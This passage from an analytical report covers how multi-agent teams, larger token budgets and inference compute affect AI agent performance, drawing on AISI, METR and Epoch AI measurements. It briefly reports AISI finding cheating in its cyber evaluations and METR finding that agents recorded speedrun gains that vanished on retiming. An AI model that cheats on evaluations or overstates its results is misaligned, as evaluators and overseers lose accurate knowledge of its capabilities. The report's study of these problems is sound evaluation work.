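Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, because there is less left to gain. The bug fixes and the Minecraft tasks fit this pattern, but on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 63%, a decentralised team still scored slightly higher. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. If the threshold holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, and teams will mostly help on tasks near the limit of what a single agent can do.

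The experiment also shows how errors spread. A lead agent that receives a wrong figure from one subagent may pass it to the others in its instructions, so they all build on the same mistake. Checking results before merging them helps. Agents in centralised teams left out a needed, established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents sent more messages in more directions.

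Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures come from token patterns in the transcripts and measure the extra work caused by poor coordination. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

### Trained swarms and very large teams

Most of these teams used models that had learned to work alone, but developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to delegate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps. Moonshot rewarded good results, gave smaller rewards for working in parallel and for finishing, and adjusted the weight of those smaller rewards during training. A permanent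 reward for parallel work could teach a model to create subagents it doesn't need. The next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents.

Tillman includes the number of agents, like the length of a chain of thought, among the things a model can learn to scale. Gains could therefore stop at the largest team used in training or continue beyond it. Moonshot allows more subagents for K2.6, but the higher limit is not evidence that the last 200 improve results.

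A model that delegates readily may still do it badly. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on eight kinds of task, all drawing subagents from the same pool of models. The lead agents could not use tools or answer the questions themselves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Merging the subagents' results was the weakest skill overall. Higher spending was associated with better results in mathematics and file downloading, but not reliably in most other tasks.

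In Gao and colleagues' tests, the lead agent strongly affected results. With the same pool of subagents, the average score was 50.5% when GPT-5.4 led and 25.2% when a small Qwen model led. But Kim and colleagues found that on web research, strong subagents under a weaker lead did better than weak subagents under a stronger one. Gao and colleagues' lead agents had to plan everything without doing any of the work, which may explain part of the difference.

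Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that Gao and colleagues tested both alone and as a lead agent. It averaged 23.8% alone and 33.1% as a lead, and scored higher as a lead on six of the eight tasks. Its score rose from 7% to 19% on tasks that required wide web searches, but fell from 40% to 34% on file downloading. The budgets were not matched, and the lead could pick other models as subagents, so teamwork alone may not explain the gain.

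Anthropic used a much larger team of agents to search for new enzymes, and announced the search in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 one brief, which was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input, using 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 tokens per session. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

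One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats beside it, in an arrangement resembling the CRISPR system used in gene editing. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNAs, but do not yet know what the system does. A University of Copenhagen scientist has questioned whether Claude made the discovery independently, saying his team had shared matching research with the model, as The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

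The search suited a large team because agents could examine most candidates separately, and combining their work required little more than choosing which reports to send. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, point out that ordinary software for such searches looks only for features chosen in advance, while human experts can notice other oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and having more agents meant more chances to notice something like this. Without a comparison run, we can't know whether a smaller team with the same tokens and more time would have found the repeats too.

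### Elapsed time and total compute

A team can finish much sooner than a single agent without using any less compute. Suppose a task takes one agent T hours, a fraction f of the work can be divided equally among n agents, and the rest has to be done in order. Then

elapsed time = (1 − f) × T + f × T / n

A 10-hour task of which 80% can be divided among 20 agents takes 2 + 8/20 = 2.4 hours. The agents still do 10 hours of work between them, 2 in sequence and 8 in parallel, so the compute does not fall. Doubling the team to 40 saves only another 12 minutes, and no team can finish in less than 2 hours, because that part of the work cannot be divided.

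Coordination adds to both the elapsed time and the total work. If briefing each subagent and merging its results takes the lead agent three minutes, a team of 20 needs an extra hour, so it finishes in 3.4 hours and does 11 hours of work. The fastest team in this example has 13 agents and takes about 3 hours 16 minutes, and adding more agents slows it down. Subtasks of uneven length cause further delay. Anthropic's lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the whole team. Even so, running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex research by up to 90%.

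Agents also spend time waiting for tools, such as a program that has to finish running. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the elapsed time of a single agent's run as

total time = sum of generation times + sum of tool times

with one term of each kind for every step. A model uses no tokens while it waits, so a long run can be cheap and a short one expensive. If the 2 undivided hours above include 90 minutes of waiting for tests, a model that writes twice as fast saves only 15 minutes. Extra agents help with waiting only if the tools can serve several of them at once.

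Ma and colleagues tested the effect in text adventure games by adding a delay to each action. They ran Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, all on the same hardware. In one game without delays, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the two larger ones when given between 50 and 120 seconds, because it could take more turns. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models took a similar number of turns, and the largest did best in all four games. The smallest models did poorly at any speed. It therefore makes sense to use a better model and more thought before each action when tools are slow, while a cheaper model may achieve more in the same time when they are fast.

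### When a team adds capability

A team of agents adds capability if it can do something that one agent could not do with the same total tokens and unlimited time. By that standard, the financial analysis result is the best evidence here, because the team scored 28 points more than a single agent with the same token budget. But the budget was tiny, and a single agent with more tokens might have caught up. Anthropic's 90.2% gain is weaker evidence because the team used more tokens than the single agent.

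The case that multiple agents add capability is strongest when the material is too large for one context window and splits into parts that agents can summarise without losing what matters. A single agent can work through such material by compacting its history, but each summary may drop something it needs later. A reviewer with a fresh context can also catch mistakes that the original agent would repeat, if it has some way to recognise them.

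When one agent could do the same work in sequence, a team's main advantage is speed. Speed can determine whether the work is useful, for example when a company has to repair a security flaw before attackers exploit it. But a team usually costs more in total than a single agent, and finishing sooner does not in itself bring the cost date forward. When the steps depend closely on each other, as in the Minecraft tasks, a team may cost more and do worse.

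## What larger token budgets gain on agent tasks

Agents usually do better with larger token budgets, but the gain depends heavily on the task, the budget at which the comparison starts and how researchers score a run. The most thorough measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI researchers have reported gains of about 1 percentage point and of about 25% on the same benchmark, which are compatible because the comparisons start from different budgets.

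### AISI's main experiment

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (12 very hard mathematics problems), HealthBench (100 medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (100 expert-level questions from many subjects). They also reused AISI's results on 71 short cybersecurity exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on one long exercise, with up to 100 million.

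The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and let the agent submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the harness prompted the agent to refine it or try something different. In half the runs, the harness reported only that it had saved the answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition.

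A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring is generous, because a user without an answer key would have to pick one of the answers, probably the last. Counting only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents reached good answers and then made them worse. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

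### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues collected the limits that other evaluators normally set, converted them to tokens and measured how much scores rose when agents could use more. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on one scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
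|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and HLE, are also very uncertain. Their ± figures, which the researchers do not define, are almost as large as the gains themselves. The test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and the average gain is fewer than two extra problems per model. These problems also come from the public part of the benchmark, which newer models may have seen in training.

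TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro scores, by contrast, nearly plateaued, rising by a third of a point when the budget nearly doubled. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes similar plateaus on question-answering benchmarks.

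Some of this flattening may come from the harness. To prevent endless loops, a second model ended a run when three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. In runs without feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of them on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens. A larger budget could not have helped the runs stopped this way. Without the rule, the agent might have found a new approach, or it might have repeated itself until its tokens ran out.

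### Where the 25% comes from

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the range that other evaluators use (7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro). AISI's comparison starts near the bottom of that range, so it includes the steep part of the curve that the other comparison leaves out.

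For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is arguably fairer. The benchmark's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest. But the median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks normally get closer to 1 million. For SWE-Bench Pro, the fairer starting point depends on the evaluator, because published limits range from 50 to 250 turns, or roughly half a million to 16 million tokens.

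AISI does not specify whether the 25% gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A score that ends at 65% would have started at 40% if the gain was 25 points, or at 52% if it was a relative increase of 25%.

### More answers and better feedback

Agents did better on all five benchmarks when they could submit more than one answer. From the first answer to the highest score reached, average success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on HLE. Agents made at least 90% of the gain within three or four answers on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on HLE.

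Telling the agent whether it was right made the largest difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback is also least realistic there, because someone who can tell an agent that its answer to an expert-level question is wrong usually knows the answer already. The 9-point gain is therefore a better estimate of what a user could get, though even that includes correct answers the agent may have discarded. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

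Feedback is more natural in software, where a developer can often run tests. On TerminalBench, agents with feedback reached 90% of their gain from resubmission within 5 answers, while agents without it needed up to 14. Feedback may therefore save money on these tasks even if it doesn't let agents solve many more of them.

### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare one run on the whole budget with ten separate runs on a tenth of it each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

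| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

An agent answering an HLE question needs no files or tools, so it loses little by starting again, and a fresh start can free it from a wrong idea. A software task takes many steps before the first useful result, so ten agents splitting a small budget would each run out of tokens before reaching it. Newer models gained less from separate runs, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better with one long run.

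As with repeated attempts in general, ten runs help a user only if someone can pick out the right one. The grader could also have inflated the results by accepting wrong answers. The researchers largely rule this out for HLE. They had two stronger models regrade a sample and found that the original grader had accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Their defence of the HealthBench result is weaker. The grader's scores differed from those of the stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The researchers argue that the errors cancel because they go equally in both directions. Errors do cancel in an average, but picking the highest of several scores favours those the grader set too high. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of ten equally good answers would score about 0.37 too high. In practice the errors cluster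 on particular questions, which reduces the effect, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from grading noise.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within reach if at least two separate runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that solve a task within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

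Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis. For a task of average difficulty, the fitted chance of being within reach was higher for the newest model than for the oldest by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. On the cyber exercises, the fit implies that the newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's output tokens, or about 40% on the exercises that every model could solve. The share was about two-thirds on TerminalBench and four-fifths on SWE-Bench Pro, while FrontierMath and HLE showed no clear change. These reductions do not translate directly into lower bills, because output tokens exclude the history that an agent resends with every call.

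Although newer models did better on average, AISI also found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

The cyber exercises show the steadiest gains. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, compared models released before and during November 2025. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, though older models gained less from larger budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens.

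At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is little for a task that would take an expert hours. AISI and Irregular also tracked the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because almost no attempts succeed on a tiny budget. It later rose because the extra tokens went increasingly to runs that had already gone wrong.

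A larger budget can raise both the success rate and the number of tokens used per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and between 117 and 167 million at the larger one, depending on how early the successful runs finish. Results with the larger budget are better evidence of what the model can do, but anyone who can choose among many tasks and needs only some of them solved would spend less per success with the smaller one.

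### How many tokens longer tasks need

For its July post, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. The data cover 78 cyber exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. In both sets the relation is roughly a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person eight times as long needs eight times as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs 4.3 times as many. Tokens per human hour therefore stay constant or fall as tasks get longer, at least for the cheapest successes, which would keep the cost ratio from rising with task length alone.

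AISI illustrates the relation with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round numbers rise much faster than the fitted exponents imply. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, so even with a = 1, a week-long task would need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while AISI's illustration implies about a million times as many. The exponents are safer to use within the range of the data. For tasks that take weeks, there is too little evidence to choose between the exponents and the round numbers.

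Using only the success with the fewest tokens for each task also affects the slope. Agents solve short tasks many times, so the minimum comes from a large pool and may be a very lucky run. A long task may have only one or two successes, whose token use is closer to typical. This makes the relation look steeper than it is. But long tasks that need more tokens than the limit never appear among the successes, which makes it look flatter. The figures also exclude tokens used in failed attempts, so they show the least a success can take, not what a user should expect to use.

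If the relation holds even approximately, models with a fixed token budget will fail the longest tasks first. One of AISI's exercises would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

The token budget also changes the time horizon. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on the short cyber exercises rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. That is nearly three doublings, or about a year of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

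The token budget grew 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. If agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold under the power law. Agents must therefore also have failed many long exercises for reasons that more tokens did not fix.

Larger token budgets raise the growth rate of horizons as well as their level, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. For models released in the year before the post, AISI's estimated horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at the small budget. If horizons doubled every five months at the small budget, they would double about every three months at the large one. A forecaster who used the small-budget trend would then underestimate future horizons by more each year.

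The 14-hour figure is best treated as rough. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in the suite took people 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task tested, unless AISI has added longer ones. In May, AISI warned that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that even with that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. This is hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of 2 hours at the same budget, unless the two results cover different tasks or models.

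AISI calculated the small-budget horizon from longer runs, counting a success as a failure if it came after the small budget would have run out. METR cautions that this matches a real test at a small budget only if agents work the same way whatever budget they expect. An agent that knows its limit may work differently, as a person would with a day to finish a job instead of a week. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, a problem that affects the results at both budgets.

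Lyptus Research, a separate safety research firm, also found a longer horizon with a larger budget. It estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When the firm reran the model's failures with 10 million tokens, the estimate rose to 10.5 hours, according to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. But because the firm reran only the failures, the model could pass tasks it had first missed by chance without risking its earlier successes. Some of the rise would probably have appeared even with the same budget.

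### Software projects that take people weeks

Epoch AI and METR built the *MirrorCode* benchmark to find out what agents can do with very large token budgets. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against some of the tests, but about a third of the tests, on average, stay hidden until the end. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test, and its current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

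Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect, though not strictly a solution. Epoch AI roughly guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the job. At 40 hours a week, the agent would therefore cost between about 40 cents and $3 per hour of human work. Many software benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10, which is at most 4% of what this run cost.

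The agent has an unusually good source of feedback, because it can use the original program to settle any question about what the new version should do. A company moving an old system to a new programming language has the same advantage, but one building a new product does not. Agents may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

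A huge budget did not make up for a weaker model. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The benchmark's developers, quoted by Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

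### When the agent can see its score

On some research tasks, such as the open-ended machine-learning engineering problems in METR's RE-Bench, an agent can measure its progress as it works. The best score on these problems kept rising on a logarithmic scale as METR staff added attempts with models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff had expected these models to level off quickly, METR's Joel Becker recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*.

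Performance in a single attempt usually levels off. The gain came from running the agent many times and keeping the best result, which works on RE-Bench because the agent can see each result's score. A harness could do the same within one long run by starting over every few hours, so whether performance plateaus depends on the harness as much as on the model.

Becker suspects that several other benchmarks understate agents' abilities in this way. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. On PostTrainBench, agents have 10 hours to improve a small language model. Several stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score better. A larger budget would not help these agents unless the harness also got them to continue.

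Keeping the best score can also make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries enough changes will eventually record a faster time by luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but when METR timed their final versions again, neither was faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than they had recorded.

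METR also compared the agents with people on equal spending. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Agents matched or beat people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model, and above that people achieved more for the same money. Most of the agents' costs were for running experiments, not for tokens. The estimate of human costs comes largely from interviews with two contributors, so the exact budget at which people overtake agents is uncertain. But METR found the same pattern as in earlier benchmarks, with agents ahead at small budgets and behind at large ones.

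### The case for reporting curves

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, argues that evaluators should plot performance against compute instead of publishing single scores. He also proposes updating developers' frameworks for judging dangerous capabilities to account for realistic high spending. Readers currently get little information about compute. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit.

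As METR points out, a single score is still adequate when the curve flattens at a low budget, and HealthBench seems to be such a case. To find that out, evaluators have to run a model at large budgets at least once, which is affordable for short tasks. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 cyber exercises cost about $3,550 per model, and the same runs supply the scores at all smaller budgets. Tasks like the largest in MirrorCode are much harder to afford, since a single attempt can cost thousands of dollars. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

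Most of these measurements stop at models from the first half of 2026. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), published in November, tested newer models on designing the physical layout of analog circuits. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. OpenAI's models did more work on larger circuits, whereas several open-weight models had already used much of their budget on small ones, which left little to add. The researchers infer that most of the agents could still gain from more tokens. But they didn't test the same model at several budgets, so although GPT-6 Astra used tokens better than GLM-5.3, the results don't show how much a larger budget would improve either model's score.

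## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A weaker model with a large token budget can sometimes match a stronger model with a small one. How much extra inference this takes determines whether a developer can reach a given level of ability before paying for a larger training run, and whether many people could afford to use a model at that level.

### Curves of equal capability

An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that reach the same score on a test. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical, both logarithmic, the curve is roughly L-shaped. In the middle it slopes downwards, because a model with less training needs more inference. The left end is almost vertical because a model with too little training lacks the knowledge or skill for the task, and no number of tokens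 makes up for that. The bottom end is almost flat because even an excellent model has to read the question and write an answer. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the range between these ends, where one kind of compute can replace the other, at a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

The slope of the curve is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute raises a score by 8 points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute raises it by 6. Replacing the tenfold increase in training compute then takes 8/6 = 1.33 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 22 times as much.

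The rate gets worse as inference replaces more of the training. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this formula to short programming problems:

log(−log Q) = c + a log C + b log k + d log C log k

Here Q is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, C is the training compute, and the other letters are constants from the fit. The last term is there because better-trained models gained more from extra attempts. Along a curve of constant Q, the exchange rate is

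(a + d log k) / (b + d log C)

Both brackets are negative over the range of the data, and so is d. Moving towards less training and more attempts makes the top bracket larger in magnitude and the bottom one smaller, so each further reduction in training requires more additional attempts than the last. The formula predicted results for larger training runs and more attempts with an average error of about 8%, though only for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

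*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. Training increases the return on repeated trials until that effect levels off. Before then, a calculation that assumes a fixed return underestimates the value of training.

### The estimate from 2023

The best-known estimate is from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They expected that on most language tasks, making up for one order of magnitude less training compute would take one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Tasks that need specific facts were an exception, because more inference compute can't supply facts the model didn't learn in training.

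The estimate is based on several techniques. The table shows, in orders of magnitude, how far each one could shift compute between training and inference without changing performance.

| Technique | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Removing unimportant parameters after training | about 1 | about 1 |
| Searching more moves in the board game Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
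| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

The first two techniques use extra training compute to save inference compute, while the others can save training compute. The last row describes tasks such as writing a program that passes automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in that row's estimate, because they had extrapolated their formula over twice the range of the data, and a mathematics benchmark showed returns falling to zero. They thought a combination of techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude on other tasks, but that the gains from most techniques would partly overlap. They had too little data to estimate a rate for chain of thought, which has since become the main way to use inference compute.

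### An estimate with reasoning models

The research organisation MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If extra inference could replace training, a model below that limit might become as dangerous as one above it. In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla collected published results on four benchmarks, grouped the runs by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

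Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. Models with more training also scored higher at every token budget. In every half-year period, scores levelled off at some budget, although that budget generally grew over time.

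The token counts are totals for the whole test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes the tests that supplied the data, lists 198 questions for GPQA-Diamond. If each run covered the questions once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists 7,690 tokens per question for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 4,840 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both reasoning models. The analysis therefore probably compares large models that answered almost directly with smaller models that were trained to reason. If so, some of the smaller models' success came from newer training methods, and giving an older small model 14 times more tokens would achieve less.

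The models in each group also differ in ways other than training compute and tokens. A wordy model with a mediocre score can pull down the average at large budgets even if every model in the group would improve with more tokens. A plateau in these averages is therefore weak evidence that any one model would stop improving. Many groups contain few runs, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. Ruiloba Portilla names the shortage of data as the main limitation.

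Counting tokens instead of computation biases the result the other way, because a token from a smaller model takes fewer operations. If developers increase parameters and data in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then take 4.6 times as much computation, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. On that assumption, replacing training compute takes less inference compute than the headline figure suggests.

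The rate also applies to a fairly low score. GPT-6 Astra now reaches 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and models trained with 10²⁴ operations may be unable to match that at any token budget. Three of the four benchmarks use short questions, and the fourth uses questions about long documents. On a multiple-choice question, more reasoning can stop helping after a few thousand tokens, whereas an agent on a long task keeps getting new information from its tools. This may be why Ruiloba Portilla finds plateaus on all four benchmarks while AISI's agents were still improving on command-line tasks at 10 million tokens.

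### Two models released together

Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, which removes most differences in training methods. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one, so counting tokens distorts this comparison much less.

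The larger model scored higher at every budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of programming for scientific problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer support, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of a model's gain comes from just two settings, low and high effort, and the ratio between two gains can become very large when the smaller gain is close to zero. The 5.15 figure is therefore much less certain than which model gained more.

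The larger model generally gained more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. If that holds for every extra token, the smaller model falls further behind as both use more. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on hard tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it does so most effectively on hard, long ones. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports the first reading with a theoretical model in which the system generates several answers and a scoring model picks one. In this setup, extra attempts beat extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

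Ord is concerned that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At Villalobos and Atkinson's basic rate, making up for that thousandfold difference in training compute would take between a thousand and a million times more inference compute. They expected this to be possible only for tasks where answers are easy to check. Mathematical proofs and some kinds of hacking may be such tasks, so the concern is stronger for them than for most other work.

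### Reinforcement learning has its own exchange rate

Compute for reinforcement learning may have quite a different return from compute for the original training, though most of these estimates treat the two as one quantity. Ord compared the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in inference would replace a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning.

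Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also argues that inference is often the cheaper choice when a model can do the task at all, but it questions the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one smaller experiment, the better of two methods had more than twice the slope of the other.

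Reinforcement learning can also make tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference. This moves the vertical arm of the equal-capability curve to the left. The gain comes largely from teaching models to use longer outputs well, so a developer who does more reinforcement learning usually has to pay for more inference too.

### Train-to-Test scaling laws

A developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Many developers have followed the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute if the compute needed to run the model doesn't matter.

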